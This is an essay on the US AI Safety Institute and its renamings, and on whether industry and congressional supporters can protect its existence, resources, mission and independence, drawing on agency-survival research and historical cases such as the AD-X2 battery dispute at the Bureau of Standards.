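# Industry and congressional supporters as protection for the US AI Safety Institute

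## The institute, its changing names and what supporters can protect

The US AI Safety Institute is a small government office that tests advanced AI models and writes voluntary guidance on measuring and managing their risks. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The department founded it in November 2023, under President Joe Biden, and it has been renamed twice under President Donald Trump. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

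In 2024 technology companies and civil-society groups asked Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute permanently in law, and legislators of both parties took up the idea. Students of government have long held that such supporters keep an agency alive. The institute does not fit that view neatly, because Congress never passed the law and the institute still exists, though with a new name, a new mission and no permanent director. Whether its supporters succeeded depends on what one thinks they were protecting.

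### Why a measurement agency tests AI

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because, according to NIST (2009), the country's "second-rate measurement infrastructure" lagged behind those of Britain and Germany and held back American industry. Its staff keep the national standards of measurement, calibrate instruments, and develop test methods for things like computer chips and atomic clocks. NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory federal agency" in its *General Information*, and it does not license products or fine anyone. Firms follow its guidelines because they find them useful or because someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, insists on it.

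NIST was working on AI well before the institute existed. Since January 2021, a section of Title 15 of the U.S. Code has required the agency to advance AI standards and guidelines and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The same section allows NIST's director to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including how well they withstand deliberate attack. In 2022 Congress also authorized testbeds to find the conditions under which such systems fail. NIST published the framework in January 2023, so by that autumn it had staff who knew the subject, a legal mandate to work on it by voluntary means, and some practice in getting companies to take part.

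There was no AI regulator to give the job to. Even in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress had enacted no law creating broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. When the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would build on NIST's "long history of developing standards", and two weeks later NIST (2023) presented the institute's first workshop as a continuation of the collaboration behind the risk framework. Another reason for choosing NIST, though harder to document, is probably that companies find it easier to agree to requests from an agency that cannot punish them. The models belong to these companies, and a government that cannot demand access has to ask for it.

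### An institute made by announcement

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which instructed federal agencies on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Two days later the Commerce Department announced that it would establish the institute, through NIST, to support the work the order had assigned to the department. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. It would also work with its British counterpart.

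Congress did not pass a law establishing the institute. The section of the U.S. Code on AI standards refers throughout to "the Institute", but the term there means NIST itself. The Center for AI Policy argued in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that because an administrative change within an agency had created the institute, another departmental decision could change its scope or end it. The group was lobbying for a statute, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the legal point is sound.

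In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped to shape the executive order, as the institute's first director. In the Department of Commerce's announcement of the appointment, Kelly put the tasks in Biden's order first and hoped to make the institute "a long-term asset for the country and the world." Those two aims were less compatible than they may have seemed at the time, since the next president could cancel the order. Raimondo later brought in Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. According to the department's announcement of the enlarged team, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, the most capable ones, with a focus on abilities that matter for national security.

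The institute began with work of a kind NIST had done before. Staff started on voluntary guidelines for practices such as red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 organizations, including companies, trade groups, universities and civil-society bodies, to contribute to those guidelines. The testing agreements were newer to NIST. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* dates the institute's formal agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. These agreements made possible pre-deployment testing, in which government staff evaluate a model before its developer releases it.

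Nobody had to act on the results. A developer could refuse to sign an agreement, or could sign, learn that its model had a dangerous flaw, and release it anyway. Biden's order imposed two reporting duties under a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Companies developing certain powerful models had to tell the government about their training and testing, and holders of very large computing facilities had to disclose the facilities' locations and computing power. Neither duty required anyone to heed the institute, and both lapsed when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The institute outlived the order it was meant to serve, but its agreements with developers are still voluntary, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes clear.

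### Authorization and appropriation

In 2024, supporters wanted Congress to authorize the institute, but it has received only appropriations. This difference matters for what happened to it afterwards.

An authorization is a statute that establishes a body or program and says what it is for, but provides no money. An appropriation is the law, normally a yearly one, that lets an agency spend. Congress is supposed to pass the authorization first. As Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, written for the Congressional Research Service, this order is required by House and Senate rules, adopted in 1837 and 1850 respectively, and not by the Constitution. If a spending bill includes money for an unauthorized purpose, a House member can object and the chair may then strike the item, unless the House has waived the rule beforehand. The Senate's rule applies mainly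 to amendments that individual senators offer on the floor, so senators often have no grounds to object.

Once such a bill becomes law, the missing authorization no longer matters for that year's money. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, says the appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization." But under House rules, past appropriations do not authorize future ones, and neither does an executive order unless it derives from a statute. A body can therefore receive annual funding for years without becoming more secure in law.

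The House accepts a broad grant of authority as cover for a specific activity, and NIST has a broad grant for AI, so its spending on testing AI models has a reasonable legal basis. But no statute establishes the institute as a separate body with its own name and director. A secretary who closed it and moved the testing to another part of NIST would therefore not be defying such a statute.

The spending laws have not filled that gap. Federal Budget IQ reports that the explanatory statement accompanying the fiscal year 2026 spending agreement directed at least $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through the center. NIST's whole appropriation that year was about $1.85 billion. The wording sets a maximum for the center's expansion but no minimum. It also appears in an explanatory statement, and under a Government Accountability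 Office principle that Saturno also sets out, the intent of Congress has to come from the text of the act. An agency that ignores such a statement annoys the people who write its next budget, which is a real deterrent, but a political rather than a legal one.

Congress can authorize a body and give it duties but appropriate no money, which leaves the duties in law with nobody to perform them. A statute for the institute would have protected its existence and at least some of its purpose, but it would not have funded any tests.

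### What a president or secretary can change alone

The institute's name has been easier to change than that of NIST itself. Congress passed a law in 1988 to rename the National Bureau of Standards as NIST, as CounselStack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* records. The institute got its second name in June 2025, when Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, simply announced it, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that he did so "under the direction of President Trump." The third name came in autumn 2026, around the time NIST gave its general page about AI the title *Super intelligence*. NIST last modified that page on 30 September 2026.

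The institute's director is just as exposed, because the appointment requires no vote. The head of NIST needs the Senate's consent, which the current head, Arvind Raman, received on 18 May 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). In April 2026 a new director of the institute took the post and lost it within days, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), carried by ABC News.

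The department can also revise the institute's duties, since it wrote the original list. The institute has stayed inside NIST, but a secretary could move it elsewhere in the department, and by November 2026 the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Publication may be the easiest thing to change, because no statute requires the institute to release test results and it could stop without an announcement.

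Other laws still apply. For example, the department cannot move money between appropriation accounts without legal authority. Within those limits, the executive branch can choose the institute's name, director, duties and location, and control the publication of its findings.

### Existence, resources, mission, independence

Supporters may protect four things: the body's continued existence, its money and staff (resources), its purpose (mission), and its freedom to reach and publish findings (independence). Any one of these can be lost while the others remain, so "Did the institute survive?" is too imprecise a question.

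A hypothetical office of thirty people tests AI models for dangerous abilities and publishes every result. If the secretary abolished the office but moved all thirty people, with their budget and tests, into a neighboring laboratory where they carried on and published as before, the office would no longer exist, but very little else would be lost. If the office stayed open but Congress cut its budget by two thirds, the loss would be one of resources, because the ten people who remained would do the same work just as freely on fewer models.

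In another case, funding holds steady, but the secretary tells the thirty staff to stop looking for dangers in American models and to measure how good foreign ones are. They do this honestly and publish all their results. The office has lost its mission in the sense that it now has a different purpose, a change usually called reorientation when the agency still exists. In the last case, the office loses its independence. Nothing changes on paper, and the same thirty people run the same tests for danger, but an aide to the president now reads each report and decides which ones to release.

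These categories overlap somewhat. A deep enough cut in staff limits what an office can attempt, and so changes its mission in practice. Mission and independence are the easiest pair to confuse, but choosing what an office studies is different from controlling what it reports. Elected officials are entitled to choose what it studies, since deciding what agencies are for is a large part of their job. Control over its findings is more troubling, because a safety test is worth little if its sponsor can suppress an unwelcome result. Outsiders are also slowest to notice a loss of independence, because closures and budgets are public, while an unpublished report may leave no trace.

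### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **1 November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute, two days after Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2024:** Elizabeth Kelly becomes the first director, and the consortium starts.
- **July 2024:** Companies and civil-society groups ask Congress to put the institute into law.
- **August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements.
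- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **3 June 2025:** Secretary Lutnick announces the change of name to CAISI.
- **April 2026:** A new director takes office and loses the post within days; a successor later resigns.
- **August 2026:** Congress begins asking why the center has stopped releasing some safety reports.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- **24 November 2026:** CAISSI requests comments on draft testing guidance, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

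## The theory that agencies survive through their supporters

The idea that outside supporters keep government agencies alive took shape in American political science in the late 1940s. It comes down to a short argument:

1. An agency needs political support, because its formal authority (its statute, its orders and its budget) does not give it enough power to do its work.
2. The people and organizations that the agency serves can supply this support.
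3. The president, the department's secretary and Congress respond to it.
4. Therefore an agency with strong supporters keeps what it has.

Scholars rarely dispute the first step, but they have had more trouble with the second and third. In the fourth, "what it has" could mean an agency's existence, resources, mission or independence.

### Where an agency gets its power

"Power and Administration" (1949) by Norton Long, the classic statement of the theory, begins with the sentence "The lifeblood of administration is power." Textbooks of the time described authority as flowing down a hierarchy from the chief executive. Long thought this left out most of what administrators worry about. He argued that a cabinet can lend its own power to the agencies that carry out its program if parties are disciplined and it has a secure majority. American parties lacked that discipline and presidents could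 not rely on Congress, so nobody at the top had enough power to share. An agency could have a valid statute and a record of winning in court and still get nothing done, because legislators or rival agencies blocked it and nobody important took its side. Its leaders had to find their own allies, mainly among the groups that gained from its programs.

Herbert Simon and his colleagues linked such support to survival a year later. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) quotes their statement that each agency looks to legislators, clients and other interested groups for "the power it needs to carry on its program and survive." Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi later put this idea in testable form. If an agency's ties to its clients strengthen with time, it should be in most danger just after its creation and become a little safer every year.

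Durant (2015), in *Whither Power in Public Administration*, finds support for the arguments in Long's essay but says they need refining. Durant rejects Long's claim that competition for power would make agencies better coordinated, and adds that the system Long defended produced biases toward special interests.

Francis Rourke tried to explain why some supporters help an agency more than others in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Public Policy*, a textbook published in three editions between 1969 and 1984. He traced an agency's power to its expertise and its constituency, and thought that leadership and morale determined how well the agency used them. A constituency's strength depends on its size, geographic spread, cohesion and intensity of feeling. A larger constituency has more votes. Spread matters because members of Congress represent particular areas. A program with beneficiaries in 400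 House districts gives 400 members a reason to protect it, while one whose beneficiaries all live around San Francisco gives only a handful a reason. A group without cohesion makes incompatible demands, and legislators can choose whichever is easiest to meet. If supporters don't feel strongly, they may agree with the agency but do nothing to help it.

These qualities seldom come together, because large groups tend to be lukewarm. Veterans are an exception because they are numerous, organized, present in every district and very attentive to their benefits. The AI companies that backed the institute are nearly the opposite, since they are rich but few and most are headquartered in one state.

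### Who gains and who pays

James Q. Wilson, in works including *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) and *Bureaucracy* (1989), tried to predict whether an agency would have a constituency. He asked whether few or many people gain from a policy, and whether few or many bear its burdens. People with a large stake have more reason to organize than people with a tiny one, who usually leave it to others.

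| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Many pay** | *Client politics.* The beneficiaries organize and those who pay hardly notice. The agency has loyal friends and few enemies. | *Majoritarian politics.* Nobody has much reason to organize, so support depends on general opinion. |
| **A few pay** | *Interest-group politics.* Both sides organize and the agency works between them. | *Entrepreneurial politics.* Those who pay organize. The agency depends on a skilled advocate, a scandal or a sympathetic press. |

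An agency can fall into more than one of Wilson's categories, depending on the task. Looking for dangers in AI models benefits the public and burdens a few developers, which makes it entrepreneurial politics. Writing measurement standards that help the same developers reassure their customers is much closer to client politics. If Wilson is right, companies will defend the standards work more reliably than the search for dangers, even when one office does both.

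Client politics gives an agency its most reliable supporters, but Wilson did not think it healthy. In an earlier essay, *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, he had listed three undesirable ways political power can accumulate in bureaucracies, one of which was giving private parties power over a public agency.

### What agencies pay for support

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), published the same year as Long's essay, is the best-known account of that danger. It examines the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress founded in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. Private power companies wanted it abolished. To win local support, the authority's leaders handed its farm program to the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off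 farmers. As a result, farm leaders who might have opposed the authority defended it, and the electricity program survived.

In return, the authority sided with the Farm Bureau against other New Deal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor tenants. It also retreated from its policy of keeping wide belts of land around its reservoirs in public hands, and its farm program did little for tenants or Black farmers. Selznick called this process cooptation, meaning that an organization absorbs outsiders into its decision-making to remove a threat to its stability or existence. All three premises of the theory hold in this case. The authority survived and kept its money, but it lost part of its mission to its supporters.

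Samuel Huntington described a worse bargain in "The Marasmus of the ICC" (1952); marasmus is a medical term for wasting away. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railroads, with support from farmers and shippers. By the middle of the twentieth century its main supporters were the railroads, which praised it and defended its independence from the president. In return, by Huntington's account, the commission gave them higher rates and rulings that favored them over trucks and barges. This tied the commission to an industry that then declined. The rest of the transport industry distrusted it, and Congress and presidents gave new responsibilities to other bodies. Huntington thought the commission should lose its independence. Congress did not abolish it until 1995, so an agency in this condition can evidently last for decades.

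Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) explains how some agencies avoided both outcomes. Carpenter studied the Post Office and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. In his sense, an agency has autonomy when it can obtain policies that politicians and organized interests would not have chosen, because refusing would do them too much harm. The Post Office won a parcel service despite opposition from express companies, and a savings bank despite opposition from bankers. It had the support of farmers, merchants and campaigners against vice, who agreed on little else. When support is this varied, no single group can dictate terms by threatening to leave, and politicians cannot easily dismiss the support as partisan or self-interested. The groups must also believe that the agency does something nobody else could do as well, a reputation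 that takes years to earn. The Interior Department, with less capacity and a poorer reputation, never gained the same freedom.

*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) offers more recent evidence for the theory. It compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s or 1990s. Three disappeared, including the Interstate Commerce Commission, while the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes the endowment's survival partly to the lively network of groups around it. With only one survivor among four cases, though, many other differences between the agencies could explain the result.

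### Writing protection into law

Supporters can weaken, change their minds or lose an election. In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989), Terry Moe argues that the people who create an agency write protections into statute because they will eventually lose power and their opponents will inherit the agency. These protections include detailed duties, deadlines, fixed terms for the agency's leaders or a place outside the president's direct control. They make the agency clumsier, and its creators would not choose them if they expected to stay in office. Moe adds that opponents usually have enough votes to extract concessions, which they use to add features to the same statute that keep the agency weak.

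Even a careful design does not bind later politicians if they can abolish the agency, as Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. The Supreme Court has also held that legislation insulating agencies from presidential direction is unconstitutional, according to Emerson (2025) in *The Existential Challenge to the Administrative State*. This weakens the strongest of Moe's devices, but it does less damage to a plainer statute that establishes an office and lists its duties, because such a law need not stop the president from directing the office's staff.

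### How long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count of agency survival in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 organizations he listed inside the executive departments in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973 and 27, or 15 percent, had gone. Lewis reports the result as 27 out of 421, which would be 6 percent, but the 421 includes organizations created after 1923.

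Kaufman admitted that his method was biased toward survivors. An agency that Congress created in 1933 and abolished in 1943, for example, appears in neither of his two lists. Lewis avoided this problem by tracking agencies from their creation. Using the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, he listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and recorded when any of them ended. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis's article gives this share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis's data cover about 6,550 agency-years, so an average agency had nearly a 4 percent chance of ending in any given year, compared with about 0.3 percent implied by Kaufman's figures.

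Much of this difference probably comes from how the samples were built. Lewis also included agencies outside the cabinet departments, which may be more fragile, and he defined an ending fairly broadly. He did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved as a whole, but he did if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff kept working elsewhere. Lewis's later article *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) mentions two such cases, the United States Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999.

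| Study | Agencies | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 alive in 1923 | 27 by 1973 (15%) |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–1997 | 251 by the end of 1997 (59%) |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from Lewis's list, without temporary bodies | 227 by the end of 1997 (57%) |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–1936 | 47 by 2007 (75%) |

Lewis's main finding is that an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. When one party held both the presidency and Congress, the risk was about twice as high as under divided government. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive created alone.

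Taken at face value, these estimates put the institute in a dangerous position from January 2025. A Democratic administration had created it without a statute, and Republicans now held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Lewis's model multiplies risks, so an opposing president and unified government together imply a little over three times the danger the same office would have faced under a friendly president and divided government. The estimates may not be reliable, though, especially the one for statutes, which may exaggerate what a law does by itself. An agency gets a statute because enough legislators and groups want it to have one, and those supporters might have protected it anyway.

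Carpenter and Lewis used most of the same data to ask when in its life an agency is most at risk. They assume that a politician who creates an agency does not know how good or loyal it will be, and learns mainly from rare events such as scandals and failures. Abolishing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so at first she waits for more evidence. She then closes bad agencies as their failures accumulate, leaving mostly sound ones. The risk should therefore start low, rise to a peak and fall again. Downs's argument predicts a steady fall, while reasoning like Moe's predicts a steady rise as the coalition that wrote the agency's protections breaks up.

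The hump fits the data better than either of the simpler curves. The timing of the peak is less certain. It is given as five years after an agency's creation in the abstract, but twelve in the conclusion. In the analysis that assumes least about the curve's shape, years two and five tie for the highest risk, and the difference between years one and five is borderline even by a lenient statistical standard. The institute turned two in November 2025, so by most of these estimates it has entered the risky years.

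Changes in an agency's support could also explain the hump, as Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge in a footnote. The founding coalition might protect an agency at first and then dissolve, leaving it exposed until it finds new supporters. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party in Congress and the White House, which makes this explanation less likely, but a coalition can dissolve without an election.

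How an agency was created seems to have strongly affected how long it lasted, at least among those from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 of them and found that 16 still existed in 2007. The 25 that Congress had created by law lasted 36.9 years on average. The eight created by executive or departmental orders lasted 8.5 years, though a few short-lived emergency bodies could pull down the average of such a small group. Boin and colleagues also found that the effects of such design features vary with an agency's age, and concluded that the ability to adapt matters as much as clever design. Of the New Deal agencies that died, 83 percent did so under a Democratic president and Congress, the party that had created them, which is hard to square with Lewis's emphasis on hostile successors.

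The most serious gap in this research, for the theory about supporters, is that the large datasets do not measure support. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that they would have needed to record each agency's interest-group ties in each of more than 6,000 agency-years. We can therefore learn a good deal from the statistics about elections and legal form, but much less about whether a strong constituency keeps an agency alive, and even less about mission. Lewis concedes that the death rate he found might be higher if he had counted agencies whose missions changed so much that they became fundamentally different bodies. An office that keeps its place in a department while its name and purpose change would count as a survivor in his data, if the directory listed an office that small at all.

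### The cuts of 2025

Carpenter and Lewis left out agencies that an administration cripples without formally abolishing, partly because they considered this rare. It was not rare in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for President Trump, tried to shut down a series of small agencies in all but name. *DOGE's Final Failure*, from the newsletter Wake Up To Politics, reports that DOGE put almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, which runs community-service programs, on leave and ordered an end to almost half of the agency's grants. DOGE also demanded staff cuts at the National Endowment for the Humanities. A year later, the newsletter judged the campaign a failure. That may be right if the aim was to make the agencies disappear, but a group that lost its grant halfway through a project had less reason to feel protected.

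The US Agency for International Development fared worse. Congress had recognized it in a 1998 statute, but by July 2025 the administration had stopped its operations and moved its remaining programs to the State Department. In Rourke's terms it had a poor constituency, since most of the people it helped live abroad and cannot vote in American elections. The case also shows that a statute protects an agency only as far as Congress or the courts are willing and able to enforce it.

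Ideology appears to have shaped the cuts. The political scientist Adam Bonica compared the layoffs of early 2025 with a survey in which federal executives rated how liberal or conservative each agency seemed. Agencies with a liberal reputation were much more likely to lose staff. This agrees with Lewis's finding that agencies are in danger when their opponents take power. It also suggests a correction to the theory's third premise. Presidents respond to supporters whose votes, money or cooperation they need, and an agency with a liberal reputation probably has many supporters whom a Republican president does not need.

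### Why a supporter may sign a letter and later say nothing

The theory also takes for granted that supporters will act when the agency is in trouble. Whether they do depends on what it costs them. A supporter who cares only about its own interests will fight if

*added chance of success × value of what is saved > cost of fighting*

where the cost includes the risk of offending the president.

In an invented example, an AI company values a government testing office at $20 million because customers and foreign regulators trust the office's tests. While the administration is friendly to the office, 60 organizations sign a letter asking Congress to make it permanent. The company's signature raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $20,000 to the company. Signing costs $10,000 in staff time and offends nobody, so the company signs.

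A new president then threatens to close the office. If the company defended the office publicly, it would raise the chance of saving it by one percentage point, ten times as much as the signature did. That increase is worth $200,000 to the company. But the company believes that speaking out carries a 5 percent risk of losing $100 million in federal business, an expected cost of $5 million. It therefore keeps quiet, although its opinion of the office has not changed.

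| | Sign a letter under a friendly president | Defend the office alone against a hostile one | Defend it only if all 60 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what is saved | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Added chance of success | 0.1 points | 1 point | 6 points |
| Expected gain | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| Expected cost | $10,000 | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Decision | Sign | Stay silent | Join |

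The company's signature shows only that the office is worth more than $10 million to it, since signing is worthwhile above that value. The company would fight alone only if the office were worth more than $500 million to it. A letter signed in friendly times is therefore weak evidence of what its signers will do later, however many there are.

The last column shows why trade associations matter. If the 60 organizations all value the office equally, one that defends it alone produces $12 million of expected benefit for the group but pays the whole $5 million and receives only $200,000, so each would rather let another speak. If they commit to acting together, the president can hardly punish them all, the risk to each falls to perhaps a tenth of a percent, and joining is worthwhile. Such an agreement is hard to keep when a member can earn a favor by dropping out. Civil-society groups without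 federal contracts have less to lose and may well speak anyway, but a president who does not need them can ignore them.

A president could also keep the office open and running the tests that the company wants, but take away the rest of its mission. The company might value that lost part at $1 million. Even if all 60 organizations joined in, fighting for it would bring the company an expected gain of $60,000 at a cost of $100,000. The company would therefore not fight this cut, even though it would have helped to save the office from closing.

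## Three other agencies whose supporters fought for them

Two of the best-documented fights to protect a small federal office took place at NIST. In 1953 scientists defended the director of its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, after the Commerce Secretary forced him out. In 2025 manufacturers and legislators defended NIST's network of advice centers for small factories after the Commerce Department moved to stop funding some of them. The third, a medical research agency, survived an attack by back surgeons in 1995. Since 2025 it has lost most of its staff and almost stopped making grants, although Congress still appropriates money for it.

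All three agencies still exist, so we cannot use them to estimate how often supporters lose. They are more useful for learning what supporters save when they win.

### A battery additive and the Bureau of Standards

In 1947 the California businessman Jess Ritchie began selling AD-X2, a powder that he said would prolong the life of car batteries and revive dead ones. It was mostly magnesium and sodium sulfates, better known as Epsom and Glauber's salts. The Bureau of Standards had tested battery additives since 1919 without finding one that helped, and it had warned the public about them since 1925, usually without naming brands. Ritchie asked the Bureau to exempt AD-X2 from its warnings.

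Bureau scientists tested AD-X2 repeatedly. A car battery contains several separate cells, so they could add the powder to some cells and compare them with untreated cells in the same battery. Between March 1952 and May 1953 alone, they tested 378 cells in 126 batteries, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. They found no benefit. The Bureau's director, Allen Astin, personally supervised one test that followed a procedure Ritchie had recommended. *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (APS News, 2024) reports that even Ritchie could not tell the treated batteries from the others.

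Ritchie still had many satisfied customers. Martin (2025), a historian of science, writes in the magazine *Physics Today* that the Bureau's scientists thought this was because of his instructions, which told users to clean the battery's posts, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly. These steps can revive a weak battery without any powder.

The Bureau had no authority over Ritchie, and testing for regulators took up only about 0.05 percent of its budget, but its findings hurt his business. In 1950 it departed from its usual practice and let the National Better Business Bureau, a business-supported group that campaigned against false advertising, name AD-X2 in a bulletin. After the Bureau published its own circular on additives in January 1951, Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 by the end of the year. In February 1953 the Post Office, which had asked for some of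 the tests, began marking his mail "Fraudulent" and returning it to the senders.

By then Ritchie had supporters of his own. His distributors wrote to their senators, and in the second half of 1951 the Bureau received 40 letters about AD-X2 from 28 senators and one congressman. The staff of a Senate committee on small business also arranged for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to test the powder, and announced in December 1952 that the results proved its value, although MIT had not concluded this. Bureau scientists could reproduce only one of MIT's eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging.

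In January 1953 Ritchie gained his best ally, Sinclair Weeks, President Dwight Eisenhower's Commerce Secretary, who had promised to help business and had sat on the board of a company that liked AD-X2. At Weeks's request the postmaster general suspended the fraud order after three days. On 4 March an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered the Bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. A Commerce official then told the Bureau to burn its circular on them, but the two sides agreed to lock the copies away instead. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. The request was lawful because the director served at the president's pleasure, but no administration had asked a Bureau director to resign before.

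Weeks had a reasonable argument. He told the Senate committee on 31 March that the Bureau was not supposed to approve or condemn products, yet its results could lead other agencies to stop a firm's advertising or its mail, which a small business could not fight. NIST's history accepts this description of the Bureau's power as largely accurate. But Weeks also complained that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place", and many readers took him to mean that scientists should produce results that politicians liked.

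### How the scientists won

On the day the news broke, a former president of the American Physical Society called Enrico Fermi, the current president, and asked him to explore a response. Physicists were wary of politics, and Robert Bacher, one of the society's leaders, told Fermi that they had to stay out of politics while protesting against political or business considerations in judging science. Within two weeks, the society and the Federation of American Scientists had issued statements, and newspapers that had once cheered Ritchie as the little man fighting the government were defending Astin.

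Public criticism embarrassed Weeks, and he also needed the scientists' work. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave during the quarrel over car batteries, and feelings were especially strong among those who designed weapons. Their chief, W. S. Hinman, warned that losing people in just one area would set back the country's guided missile program.

Weeks had also promised expert reviews of the Bureau, and he needed eminent scientists to carry them out. He wanted the National Academy of Sciences to judge the work on AD-X2, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Bronk also belonged to the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel of outside scientists required by statute to report to the Secretary each year. Some members had privately wondered whether the affair might be a chance to get a director they preferred, but they united behind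 Astin. On 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks announced that Astin would stay until the reviews were finished.

The Senate hearings in June did little to help the Bureau's scientific case. Astin explained that testimonials meant nothing without untreated batteries for comparison, and the committee's chairman, Edward Thye, answered that so many businessmen could not all be fools. But Thye liked Astin and told him so. Martin thinks the affair might have gone differently with another director. Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal whose political enemies had driven him from the job in 1951. If Martin is right, the scientists succeeded partly because the man they were defending was quiet and conventional.

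Weeks gave Astin his job back permanently in August 1953, before anyone had ruled on whether he was right about the powder. The Academy's committee, which upheld the Bureau's work, did not report until 30 October. Weeks had acted on the unanimous advice of the Visiting Committee and the early conclusions of a separate review of the Bureau's management, led by Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. APS News implies that the Academy's report came before the reinstatement, but NIST's history, which cites the original documents, puts the reinstatement first.

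When the Academy's committee reported, it called the Bureau's battery testing excellent and said the evidence supported the Bureau's view of AD-X2. The report made little difference to Ritchie. The postmaster general had already canceled the fraud order, citing disagreement among the experts, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint about Ritchie's advertising. According to the Bureau's official history, the department apparently never lifted its ban on distributing the old reports on battery additives. In 1970 the Bureau published the results of an experiment that its staff had begun in 1953 at the Academy's request. After ten and a half years, cells treated with an additive had 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones.

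On Kelly's recommendation, the government also transferred the Bureau's weapons divisions, with 2,000 people, to the Army and Navy in September 1953. The official history attributes the transfer only partly to the AD-X2 affair, and many of the Bureau's scientists would have welcomed Kelly's call for more basic research. Kelly's committee also wanted the Secretary to share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, and the Bureau eventually stopped testing them altogether.

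The Bureau came out stronger in one respect. Astin stayed until 1969 with more authority than any earlier director, and Weeks became one of his firmest supporters. But Astin's defenders had fought for the principle that politicians should not dictate scientific results, and nobody fought as hard for the small testing program that had started the dispute. After the Bureau stopped judging commercial products, it no longer produced the kind of result that had made Weeks want to interfere.

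### The medical agency that stopped writing guidelines

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1989, with little opposition, by elevating an existing research center to an agency. The agency funded studies of which treatments work and how well doctors and hospitals deliver them. It also published guidelines for doctors on what the evidence supported. Patients stood to gain from this work, as did the insurers and government programs that paid the bills, but anyone who made a living from a treatment that did not work would lose income.

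One of the agency's research teams reviewed the evidence on lower back pain and found none that supported spinal fusion, an operation that joins two or more bones of the spine. It also found that complications were common. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute back pain that was highly critical of surgery and said that spinal manipulation could help some patients in the first month. *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery*, in the trade paper Dynamic Chiropractic, reported this with some satisfaction, since chiropractors earn their income from spinal manipulation.

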